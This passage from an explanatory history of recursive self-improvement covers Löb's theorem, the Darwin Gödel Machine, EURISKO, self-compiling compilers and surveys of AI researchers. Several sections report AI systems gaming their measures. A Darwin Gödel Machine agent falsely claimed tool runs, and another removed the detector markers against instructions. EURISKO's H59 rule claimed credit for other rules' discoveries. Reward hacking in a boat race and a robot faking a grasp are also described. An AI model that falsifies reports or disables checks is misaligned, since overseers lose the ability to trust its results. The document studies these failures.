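The agent can establish the first line by reading the successor's code. It also has to prove the second line in T, even though that line looks obvious. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, states that if T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true", then T can prove S. The agent could therefore prove the second line for every gate only if it could already prove that opening every gate is safe, in which case it would not need a cautious successor. If T could prove the line for every statement, including "0 = 1", it would also prove that 0 = 1, which a consistent system cannot do. So the agent has to reject a successor that follows exactly the same rule as the agent.

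Schmidhuber answered worries about later rewrites by having the machine make the first one only if it can prove that this rewrite is useful for all the others. Löb's theorem suggests why such a proof may be unavailable when the new program keeps the old proof system. Schmidhuber's own theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, which people can assume from outside the system but the machine cannot prove from within it. An agent could avoid the difficulty by checking a successor's actions one at a time, or by proving that a new subroutine always gives the same output as the old one, but sooner. These are modest changes compared with building a successor that discovers things its predecessor could not.

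### Partial solutions

One workaround is to give the successor a weaker proof system. If the agent uses T plus an axiom stating that whatever T proves is true, it can approve a successor that uses T alone. But that successor cannot approve another that uses T. An agent that started with 100 such axioms, each stating that whatever the system below it proves is true, could approve only 100 generations. Each generation could also prove less than the one before, whereas self-improvement requires the opposite.

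An agent that does trust equally strong successors can run into the procrastination paradox, which Yampolskiy includes in his survey. The agent may put off a change forever if the change would be just as good later. For instance, an agent that must press a button once, on any day, could leave it to the next day's version every day because it has proved that some later version will press it.

Researchers have also tried replacing proof with probability. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning, but he did not show that agents that reason this way would approve their successors. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some first results of that kind. Its agents use updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would face.

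Their simplest result concerns an agent that decides in a single calculation how it will respond to everything it might observe. If its reward depends only on what it does, and not on how it thinks, it can never do strictly better by modifying itself, because it could have chosen the same behaviour without the modification. But this agent never has to trust a later version of itself that does new thinking.

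A more realistic agent makes each choice separately, so it can fail to coordinate with itself, and this weakness gives it a reason to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues imagine an agent that chooses between a red and a green button, has its memory of the choice erased, and chooses again. It receives $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will press red now and miss the $10.

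Demski and colleagues prove that the second kind of agent has no reason to rewrite itself, but they have to assume that such failures don't happen. They also assume that each self-modification changes only one response and cannot force further self-modifications, which excludes the long chains that matter most here. Finally, they assume that the agent can estimate the value of a future choice as well as if it knew what the choice would be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move.

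These agents also have to reason about calculations they have not finished. Someone who has not calculated the trillionth digit of pi might reasonably give a 10 percent chance that it is a 7, although the digit is already determined. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) listed this "logical uncertainty" among the open problems in designing reliable agents. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues made substantial progress on this problem with logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements so that a bookmaker with limited computing power cannot easily exploit them.

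Demski and colleagues say that logical induction is not enough. An agent's early probabilities can be almost arbitrary, which is a problem for a theory that relies on what the agent would have committed to at the start. At any time, the method also covers only a finite number of statements, all of them shorter than a complete description of the agent's own beliefs. They hope that further conditions will lead to more realistic results, though they expect these to be "still woefully unrealistic".

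### Do the theorems forbid self-improvement?

In a 2015 survey, Yampolskiy described recursive self-improvement as a purely theoretical concept and collected many arguments besides Löb's theorem that it might be impossible. Some, such as the physical limits of computers, imply only that self-improvement would stop after it had gone a long way.

Other arguments concern testing. Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it has a particular kind of behaviour, such as always giving correct answers. This is a serious problem for a search through arbitrary programs, but people can still prove things about a particular program, and Yampolskiy conceded that software designed for a specific purpose can avoid the problem. Like Finney, he noted that a change may improve one ability and weaken another. He also doubted that a system could test for intelligence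 above its own level. But it could test performance, just as a weak chess player can see who wins a match and someone who could not have found a proof can often check it.

A result by Matt Mahoney appears to limit how much a self-improving program can learn unless it collects outside data. If it doesn't, anyone can reproduce its nth version from the original program and the number n. Writing down n takes about log₂ n binary digits, so a million rewrites add only about 20 binary digits of information. This information is measured by the length of the program's shortest possible description, so the program can still gain skill or speed. The rules of chess fit on a page and already determine perfect play, yet a program that knows only the rules can become a much better player.

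Yampolskiy sketched a proof that deliberate self-improvement is contradictory. If a program that cannot solve a problem rewrites itself and then solves it, the argument goes, it could solve the problem all along, because the rewriting was part of the solution. This uses "can solve" in two senses. A program may be unable to solve a problem with its present code and still be able to write code that solves it. If "can solve" covers everything the program might eventually do after rewriting itself, the proof shows only the tautology that the program will never do more than it can eventually do.

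A system's ability to understand itself may be a more practical limit. Yampolskiy notes that a squirrel cannot understand how a squirrel's brain works, and that a system's complexity might grow faster than its ability to understand itself. However, evolution improved brains without understanding them.

Löb's and Rice's theorems therefore limit how certain a system can be about its rewrites, but it can still improve by trial and error. Even MIRI thought real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. It studied such proofs because they were the best available model of abstract reasoning about a successor. The theorems offer little protection against runaway improvement, because a developer who cannot get a proof can go ahead without one.

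### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI presented in 2025, replaces proof with tests. It starts with one coding agent, a language model with a simple scaffold that lets it run commands and edit files. The system then repeats the following steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
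2. The parent examines records of its own test performance, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code.
3. The resulting agent attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and attempts more.

Zhang and colleagues ran this loop 80 times on each of two benchmarks. The share of tasks solved rose from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix problems in existing Python software, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks. The successful changes included a tool that edits part of a file instead of replacing the whole file, and a routine that makes several attempts at a task and chooses the best.

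On the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, the score had risen more, from 14 to 38 percent. Some of that gain must have been luck or a fit to those particular tasks. But much of the improvement carried over to other settings. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, which it had never seen. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5 percent of the SWE-bench tasks, while the original agent solved 19 percent with the same model.

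To test whether the recursion mattered, Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made every change. Its progress soon tapered off, which suggests that the improved agents were better at making improvements. In another version, each agent could build only on the latest one, so a single bad change held back everything after it. Because the full system kept an archive, it could return to older agents and build on changes that at first lowered the score, including two of the changes that led to the best SWE-bench agent.

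The loop left most of the system unchanged, including the language model's weights and the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes later systems, including Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the success of an agent's whole line of descendants. This is closer to Schmidhuber's requirement that a rewrite be good for all the rewrites that follow, though it relies on estimates instead of the proof he wanted.

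When tests replace proof, the quality of the tests becomes crucial. Soares and Fallenstein had warned in 2014 that passing a test may not show that a system works as intended. They cited a program meant to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program instead turned the tracks on a circuit board into a crude radio that picked up signals from nearby computers.

Something similar happened in a separate experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine. The language model sometimes wrote that it had run a tool and that all the tests had passed, when it had run nothing. Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix this. The agent's code added markers to the record whenever it used a tool, so if the detector found markers in the model's own text, the model had invented the tool use. One agent actually reduced the false reports and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another removed the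 code that added the markers, although its instructions said not to change them. It got a perfect score after only two modifications because the detector could no longer find the false reports, which continued.

The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they found that such cheating was more common when the code was visible. Omohundro had expected a system to protect the way it measures its own success. Here the researchers supplied the measure, and the search rewarded any agent that scored well on it, including one that disabled it. People could find the trick because the archive recorded every change as readable code. A system that changed its model's weights instead would leave no such readable record.

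## Why early self-improving programs stalled

Lenat's EURISKO, which he began at Stanford University in 1976, was changing its own rules by trial and error more than forty years before the Darwin Gödel Machine. It probably came closer to recursive self-improvement than any other program of its time. It made some real discoveries but needed Lenat's help throughout.

### EURISKO

EURISKO grew out of the failure of an earlier program. AM, the Automated Mathematician, started with 115 concepts from set theory and a few hundred heuristics, rules of thumb that often help but guarantee nothing. One heuristic was to look for extreme examples of a concept. Applying it to numbers and their divisors led AM to the primes, which have only two divisors. In *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, the journalist George Johnson (1984) reported that AM's results deteriorated after about 200 discoveries.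 It began defining concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even, and the share of its new concepts that were good fell from 62.5 percent to less than 10 percent.

Lenat blamed the heuristics, which he had written for sets and which suited numbers less well. *EURISKO* (1983) describes his solution, which was to store heuristics in the same format as other concepts so that the program could use heuristics to change heuristics. For example, one heuristic was that a rule that had often succeeded was worth trying to generalise. EURISKO applied this to a rule called H12, which it considered only when several conditions all held, and wrote a version that needed just one of them. The new version came up much more often but was no more useful. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. One, never to replace "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions,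 became permanent.

EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. The rules ran to more than a hundred pages, and each ship had about fifty features to decide. Lenat typed in 146 concepts from the game, and EURISKO designed fleets and tested them against one another in some 10,000 simulated battles. Most entrants in the 1981 national tournament brought about twenty large ships with enormous guns. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, with heavy armour and many small weapons. In a typical battle it lost 50 ships but destroyed 19 of the opponent's 20, leaving 46 ships against one. It won the tournament, although Lenat had never played the game before.

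The organisers changed the rules for 1982. Lenat told Johnson that they announced the final version only about a week before the tournament. A week would not have been enough the first time, but many of EURISKO's general rules about the game still applied, including one that favoured nearly extreme designs. It won again. The organisers then said they would end the tournaments if it entered and won a third time, so Lenat withdrew it.

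The second win is good evidence that EURISKO's earlier discoveries made later ones quicker, at least within one game, but those discoveries had little value elsewhere. Lenat acknowledged that the program had mainly found loopholes. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough for the ship to fight as before.

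Lenat also did much of the work. Every morning he read the results of the night's run, removed heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He divided the credit for the first win about 60/40 between himself and EURISKO, and thought neither could have won alone. The program had produced all the innovative designs, but Lenat had noticed errors that would have wasted enormous amounts of its time. In a project on computer chips, a Stanford engineering professor decided that EURISKO was working at too low a level of detail, and the team changed the level. EURISKO could improve its rules within a subject, but people still decided how to set the subject up.

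### The rule that took credit for other rules' discoveries

EURISKO scored each heuristic's worth, up to about 1,000. One of the first heuristics it wrote, H59, quickly rose to 999. Lenat was excited but could not see why it scored so highly. When he monitored H59, he found that it made no discoveries of its own but added its name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule made a valuable conjecture.

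Lenat found it hard to stop EURISKO's heuristics from inflating their own scores, because they could change any safeguard he wrote. He eventually put a small part of the code where the rest of the system could not modify it. This protected the scoring, but it also meant that EURISKO could no longer improve that part. The same choice arose with the Darwin Gödel Machine when one of its agents disabled the detector for false reports.

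EURISKO could also edit its own program. It generated a conjecture that one test for whether two things are the same was a faster special case of another, and substituted the faster test in parts of its code. A few of these changes improved the program, but most introduced bugs. Lenat had also hoped that EURISKO would improve the code that controlled its work. He wrote that its attempts had "always resulted in bugs", partly because it lacked enough programming knowledge.

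### Why the discoveries ran out

Lenat came to think that AM had succeeded largely because of the language he had written it in. AM represented each mathematical concept as a short program in LISP, a programming language with close ties to mathematics. Its definition of a set of sets, for example, checked that something was a set whose members were all sets. If AM replaced "set" with "list", it got a list of lists, another sensible concept. Small changes to short LISP programs often produced useful mathematics, whether or not the heuristics were any good.

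As AM built new concepts out of old ones, the new definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and a random change to half a page of code usually breaks it. The problem was worse for heuristics, some of which had conditions or actions more than a page long. For years, EURISKO's changes to them produced almost nothing of value. Lenat then divided each heuristic into many small parts with specific purposes. This cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to three, and the same kinds of change began to produce good heuristics.

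Lenat developed this explanation with John Seely Brown, a researcher at Xerox. It implies that a self-improving program has to keep finding new ways to represent what it knows, because each discovery makes the old representation more cumbersome. EURISKO could do some of this itself, defining about one new kind of part for every seven heuristics it found. Lenat admitted that his argument was circular so far, since he was using lessons from AM and EURISKO to explain those same programs.

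Ken Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, suggested a more specific reason: a program's new concepts must be usable as inputs for its next round of discovery, or its progress will stop. His example was the heuristic that had taken AM from sets to numbers. It replaced every item in a list with the same symbol, so that all lists of five items became identical. Lenat named the result "Numbers", but AM still treated it only as a special kind of list, with no internal structure that the heuristic could work on, and never used that heuristic again. Haase was describing the same failure as the comparison to a chain reaction with k below 1, but he identified a fault that a programmer could fix, and he was building a program called Cyrano to fix it.

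Lenat moved on to a third explanation, that his programs knew too little. In *When Will Machines Learn?* (1989), he asked why learning programs do not keep learning until they become generally intelligent. He answered that people learn mostly at the edge of what they already know, so a program that knows little has little to build on. This was the reasoning behind Cyc.

Other researchers had trouble judging between these explanations. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) complained in *AM* that the program's techniques were obscure despite its impressive performance. Lenat did not release EURISKO's code, which became public only after his death in 2023, when a programmer who posts as White_Flame (2023) found it in an old Stanford archive. Another enthusiast has since run it with almost no changes, so researchers can now check how much EURISKO did without Lenat.

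### A compiler that compiles itself

Optimizing compilers provide a simpler example of self-improvement that stops. A compiler translates the code people write into instructions a computer can run, and an optimizing compiler arranges those instructions so that the program runs faster. Since a compiler is itself a program, it can compile its own source code. Suppose a programmer writes a new compiler whose output runs twice as fast as the old compiler's:

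1. The old compiler translates the new one. The new compiler now works, but it runs slowly and needs 60 seconds to translate a certain large program.
2. The new compiler translates its own source code. The resulting version does the same job in 30 seconds and produces exactly the same output.
3. That version translates the source code again, and the result is identical to itself.

The third pass achieves nothing because the source code still describes the same optimizations. A faster compiler applies them sooner but adds no new ones. The standard build process for GCC, a widely used compiler, relies on this to detect bugs. It has GCC compile itself repeatedly, then checks that the last two versions match.

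The science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2021), in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, argued against an intelligence explosion by pointing out that compilers have compiled themselves since the 1960s, but people, not the compilers, have made all the progress since then. In his view, Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine was also an attempt to define something into existence, like St Anselm's argument that God must exist because a God who did not exist would be less great.

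The comparison with Anselm is unfair to Good, who did not claim that his definition proved such a machine would exist. The compiler is a better objection because it shows that a program can improve itself without starting a chain of improvements. Yudkowsky had made much the same point about compilers in 2008.

But a compiler can't read about a new optimization, invent one or add one to its own source code. Compiler engineers do all of these things, and an AI that could do their job would not be limited to a fixed list of optimizations. Greater speed would help such an AI, because it could try more ideas in a day. Chiang's example is therefore evidence that a program can't keep improving by rerunning the same process on itself. It provides no evidence about whether an AI that can do research would keep having useful ideas.

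### Searches that people had set up

Genetic programming, which the computer scientist John Koza popularised in the early 1990s, produces new programs instead of translating old ones. It starts with a population of random programs, tests each one on a task, keeps the best and swaps pieces of code between them to make the next generation. Koza's group used it to reinvent electronic circuits that engineers had patented. People still chose the building blocks and wrote the test used to select programs. The method also worked best on small programs. In larger ones, a random swap is likely to break something, as Lenat had found, and code that does nothing tends to build up.

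Schmidhuber had proposed in 1987 that such a system should also evolve the procedures it uses to change programs. The system would then improve its own way of improving programs, but these procedures are much harder to test than a circuit. The only way to know whether a new one is better is to run it for many generations and look at the programs it produces.

In 2016, Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a neural network to replace an optimizer, the procedure that adjusts another network's weights during training. They trained it with Adam, one of the optimizers it was meant to replace. It beat the standard human-designed optimizers on the kinds of problem it was trained on. It also worked on somewhat larger networks than those used in its training, but it failed when the researchers changed the function that each artificial neuron in those networks computes.

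Luke Metz and colleagues at Google removed this dependence in 2021. They started with a population of learned optimizers with random settings and had them train one another. Progress was slow at first and sped up as the optimizers improved, so this was a real feedback loop. But an optimizer only determines how training adjusts the weights, so even a perfect one would not change the network's design, data or task.

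Barret Zoph and Quoc Le, also at Google, automated the design of the network in 2016. A "controller" network proposed designs, the system trained each one to classify small photographs, and its accuracy served as the controller's reward. After 12,800 designs, the best network had an error rate of 3.65 percent, compared with 3.74 percent for a similar one designed by people. The search ran on 800 graphics processors for about four weeks, which would take a single processor 61 years.

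The controller could choose settings such as the size of each layer's filters and which layers to connect. It couldn't propose a different kind of network or redesign itself. Later work suggested that much of the credit belonged to the people who had set up the options. In 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that choosing designs at random from such a set did at least as well as ENAS, a leading search method, as would be expected if nearly every option was fairly good.

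### Source code and trained weights

The success of neural networks undercut Yudkowsky's picture of a seed AI that edits its own source code, because a neural network's abilities are mostly in its weights, whereas EURISKO's were in rules that Lenat could read. In 2023 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a program of about 700 lines that can run Llama 2, a language model from Meta whose smallest version has about seven billion weights. An AI that rewrote those 700 lines perfectly would get the same answers sooner, much as an optimizing compiler that recompiles itself runs faster but produces the same output.

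To become more capable, a language model would need different weights, and nobody knows how to write better ones by hand. Researchers can make small, specific changes. In 2022, for example, Kevin Meng and colleagues edited a model's weights so that it responded as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome. Making a model better at reasoning is much harder, because reasoning probably depends on a great many weights at once. Developers improve it through training, which adjusts all the weights automatically and requires a lot of computing power.

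Deep learning left another route to recursive self-improvement. The programs that train a model, select its data and test the result are ordinary source code, so an AI can improve them and thereby improve the next model. This is slower than the process Yudkowsky described, but it doesn't require the AI to understand its own weights, which no AI could do.

### The missing parts

The early programs lacked a general ability to program. EURISKO could alter a few lines that followed a familiar pattern, and the later searches could only combine options that people had listed. Today's coding agents have this ability, since they can work on large programs they have never seen before.

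They also lacked a reliable measure of "better". Compilers and architecture searches had one because their goals were narrow, such as making a program faster or classifying more photographs correctly. EURISKO's estimate of a heuristic's worth was much broader, and H59 exploited it. Modern systems have good measures for some kinds of work, where a computer can check the answer. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for discovering algorithms, tests the programs it writes this way. It is much harder to measure whether a change will make the next model a better researcher, and an AI can still raise its score by interfering with the test.

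A third requirement is an open-ended range of ideas to try. EURISKO knew almost nothing about each new subject until Lenat typed in the concepts. Language models supply the broad knowledge that Lenat had hoped to get from Cyc, and they can propose any change that someone could write as code. This removes the limits that people built into the earlier searches, but the models may still not find enough good ideas to keep improving.

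Experiments must also be quick enough to repeat many times. A simulated Traveller battle took between two and 30 minutes. In EURISKO's work on chips, about one plausible design in 500 was interesting, and Lenat thought a rate of one in a billion would have made the search hopeless in the 1980s. At one in 500, a program whose tests take 15 minutes finds something interesting about every five days. If each test required a month of training, the same search would take more than 40 years, or 500 times as many processors to finish in a month. Testing ideas on small models first avoids much of this work, and an AI with better judgement would need fewer attempts, but full-scale experiments on today's systems still take a lot of time or computing power.

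## Why most AI researchers set the idea aside

While Yudkowsky and Hanson were debating takeoff in late 2008, a panel of 25 well-known computer scientists was studying the long-term effects of AI. The president of AAAI, the main professional association of AI researchers, had commissioned the study. AAAI asked the panel to examine Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's singularity, among other ideas. Nineteen of the panelists met for a weekend in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombining DNA.

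In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the panel's co-chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and a large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. One group of panelists suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. The co-chairs thought AI researchers were in a very different situation from the biologists who had paused some of their research after just acquiring a powerful new technique. AI had advanced so gradually that its researchers called the pace somewhat disappointing.

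Horvitz and Selman gave no probability for an explosion and did not say which step of Good's argument they thought was wrong. Some panelists wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion" better and distinguish its possible forms. The panel also supported work on verifying how complex systems would behave, so its scepticism did not extend to safety research in general.

### Overpopulation on Mars

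Andrew Ng, a member of the panel, later made the best-known public dismissal. In March 2016, as chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, he told a conference that worrying about killer robots was "like worrying about overpopulation on Mars", as Higginbotham reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (2016). He thought the jobs he expected robots to take deserved more attention. A year later, he argued that hype about evil AI was covering up the problem of job losses, according to Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2017). He thought sentient machines might be hundreds or thousands of years away.

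Ng's point was that nobody needed to worry about overcrowding on Mars before the first landing, even if it might happen one day. But settlers would take generations to fill a planet, and they would see the problem coming. Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom thought superintelligence might follow human-level AI very quickly, in which case people would have to prepare before human-level AI arrived. Ng's comparison assumes a slower transition but gives no reason to expect one.

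### What researchers said in surveys

Surveys of AI researchers show less hostility to the idea than the panel's report or Ng's remarks suggest. The AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists in the early 1970s. Even then, only about half of those who answered a question on the risk of machines taking over human affairs called it "negligible", and most of the rest called it "substantial".

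Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. They asked respondents to suppose that machines could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and to estimate how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within 30 years of that point. The median answers were 10 percent for two years and 75 percent for 30 years.

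Only 170 of the 549 people Müller and Bostrom contacted replied, and 72 of those had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, where most people already took the goal seriously. That group's median probabilities for the rise to superintelligence were 15 and 90 percent. Among the 29 respondents from a list of the 100 most cited AI researchers, the medians were 5 and 50 percent. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied, but received only three more answers, too few to show whether sceptics had stayed away. They also did not ask what would cause the rise to superintelligence, so a respondent who expected human researchers to achieve it could have given a high probability.

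AI Impacts, Grace's research group, asked about the loop directly in 2016, 2022 and 2023. It presented the argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in those systems will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI. According to the argument, this feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. The group then asked, "How likely do you find this argument to be broadly correct?"

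*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compared the three surveys. In the table, "human-level AI" means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a stricter standard than Müller and Bostrom's. The first five rows give median answers, and the last gives the combined forecast.

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
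| Chance that the explosion argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Chance of explosive technological progress within 2 years of human-level AI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The same within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Chance that AI is vastly better than humans within 2 years of human-level AI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The same within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Year by which human-level AI has a 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

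Between 2022 and 2023, the expected date of human-level AI moved 13 years earlier, while opinions about what would happen after that hardly changed. The typical respondent thought the explosion argument was about as likely to be right as wrong. Some may have chosen the middle option because they had no opinion, and a tenfold speedup is much less than Good had in mind. Even so, these answers are hard to reconcile with the view that most AI researchers had rejected the idea.

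The numbers are also imprecise. In 2023, 2,778 researchers took part, 15 percent of those contacted, and only 299 answered the question about the explosion argument. The estimated dates depended heavily on the question's wording. Respondents who gave a year for each probability estimated a 50 percent chance of human-level AI within 17 years, while those who gave a probability for each year estimated the same chance within 34 years.

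Grace ran a fourth survey in 2024, but its results were still "coming soon" when she described its methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics more often expected major obstacles. The sample is small, and interest in the subject probably affected who took part, since the interviewers invited 182 people and found some of them through publications on self-improvement.

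The newest survey, described by Sandle in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026), found that more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A researcher could favour this policy without expecting an intelligence explosion. The surveys therefore show growing concern about AI, but they do not continuously track belief in the self-improvement loop after 2023.

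### Reasons to doubt it and reasons to ignore it

Most researchers thought human-level AI was too remote to worry about. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, 41 percent of the 123 people who answered said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 percent said it would take more than 50 years. As late as March 2025, according to Brookings, 76 percent of 475 researchers in an AAAI survey thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence.

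How far away human-level AI is affects how urgently people should study an intelligence explosion, but not whether one would follow. Experts have also underestimated recent progress. In a survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI to solve 33 percent of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. By November 2026, some experts thought superintelligence might arrive the following year, as Croxton reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026).

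The argument also made no prediction that anyone could test soon. It was about what would happen after machines reached a level that none had reached, and it gave no date, so an AI researcher in 2010 could not have designed an experiment to refute it. Yudkowsky did forecast a seed AI by 2020, and was wrong, but that forecast concerned only the first machine in the series.

Nobody could yet test whether there would be an intelligence explosion, so both sides relied on analogies with evolution, economies and nuclear reactors. The argument for an explosion might still be true, but the lack of tests was a good reason not to be confident of either conclusion, and a practical reason for scientists to work on something else. The charge of untestability was never entirely fair, because people could already measure some of the relevant quantities, such as how much research it takes to keep a technology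 improving. But they could not measure how much AIs contributed to AI research until AIs began doing some of it.

The idea was easier to ignore because of who argued for it. Yudkowsky had no university degree and published mostly online, Bostrom was a philosopher, and Vinge wrote science fiction. Horvitz and Selman described the views their panel doubted as those of "futurists and science-fiction authors". These backgrounds don't make the argument false, but people who build AI systems may know more about how hard those systems are to improve. They have less of an advantage in judging how growth compounds, which economists and mathematicians also study.

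Social pressure probably reinforced this neglect. A PhD student told Field and colleagues that anyone who raised the subject in academic circles risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Researchers at AI companies, however, said their leaders encouraged such discussions. Neither group's opinion is a neutral guide, since companies need to impress investors and some academics who believe in rapid progress leave to join them. Some researchers may never have examined the arguments. Many AI experts surveyed for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) had little exposure to the central concepts of AI safety.

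The idea also resembles religious prophecy, because a small group of believers expects an event that will bring either paradise or the end of the world. A character in Ken MacLeod's 1998 novel *The Cassini Division* calls the singularity "the Rapture for nerds". The resemblance is a reason to check whether hope or fear has influenced when believers expect the event, but it is not evidence about whether AI can improve AI. Warnings about nuclear war also predicted the end of the world, and they were based on weapons that existed.

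Other objections concern the self-improvement loop itself, such as diminishing returns or the fact that early self-improving programs stalled. If returns diminish fast enough, there will be no intelligence explosion, regardless of who proposed the idea or how soon human-level AI arrives.

### A small chance of a very large harm

People who thought an explosion unlikely could still have reason to study it. Müller and Bostrom argued that nobody had a compelling reason to expect AI progress to stop or superintelligent systems to be good for humanity, so research on the risks should begin early. A 1 percent chance of killing all of the roughly eight billion people alive means about 80 million expected deaths, so even a small reduction in that chance would be worth a great deal of work.

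This reply works only if the probability is more than negligible. Otherwise the same reasoning would justify spending any amount to prevent any imaginable disaster, a problem that Yudkowsky named "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. AI researchers' estimates are well above that level. In 2023, their median estimate was a 5 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, although they did not attribute all of that risk to an intelligence explosion.

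The reply also depends on early work doing some good. Ng's comparison is more persuasive here, because a plan for housing on Mars would probably be useless if nobody knew how people would live there. Legg had raised much the same objection to Yudkowsky's approach. In 2023, 54 percent of respondents called alignment a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but they generally did not think it was more valuable to work on at the time than other problems in AI. Many researchers seem to have accepted that there was a problem and left it for later.

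### Safety research moves into the laboratory

From about 2016, safety researchers increasingly worked on problems that did not depend on recursive self-improvement. In June of that year, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, most of them at Google or OpenAI, published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". They used the example of a cleaning robot to describe five ways in which a learning system might cause an accident:

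- It might knock over a vase because nobody had told it to avoid side effects.
- It might earn its reward for a tidy room by covering up the mess.
- It might cut corners when people were too busy to check its work.
- It might experiment dangerously, for example by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- It might behave badly in a building unlike the ones it had trained in.

Amodei and colleagues thought that talk of extreme scenarios could make the discussion needlessly speculative, and that it was more productive to study practical problems with existing methods. These problems can arise without a machine more intelligent than people. MIRI, which had concentrated on logic and decision theory, also published a research agenda on machine learning in 2016.

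Researchers could now produce the failures they worried about. Late in 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and drove in circles to hit them. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20 percent more than human players. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots using people's judgements of short video clips. One robot learned to place its hand between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

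Other laboratories could repeat such experiments and test possible remedies. This largely answered the complaint about untestability, though for a different set of claims. The experiments showed that a system can learn the wrong goal, which matters for a self-improving AI too. They could not show how quickly an AI would improve itself, or whether one that behaved well would still do so once it was far more capable than the people testing it.

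### Testing models for the ability to do AI research

Researchers returned to recursive self-improvement once language models could write useful code. Google DeepMind (May 2024), Anthropic (October 2024) and OpenAI (April 2025) added AI research ability to the capabilities that could trigger stronger safeguards under their safety policies. One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company.

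Researchers also developed tests of this ability. OpenAI's MLE-bench uses 75 past machine learning competitions, and its PaperBench tests whether an AI can reproduce the results of recent research papers. For RE-Bench, which METR published in November 2024, human experts and AI agents worked on the same seven research problems, such as making a program run faster on a graphics processor. The best agents scored about four times as high as the experts when given two hours per problem, but with 32 hours the experts scored about twice as high as the agents. The agents found easy gains quickly but made less use of additional time, so a short test would have greatly overstated their ability to replace researchers.

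These tests measure whether an AI can do the work, but not how much that work will improve the next AI. Sceptics and believers can still use them to measure each new model.

By 2026, some of the people who had helped set the idea aside were calling for preparations. John Schulman, who had co-written "Concrete Problems", and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, were among 1,171 employees of leading AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. They warned that automated research might advance AI faster than people could understand or control it, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of AI development.

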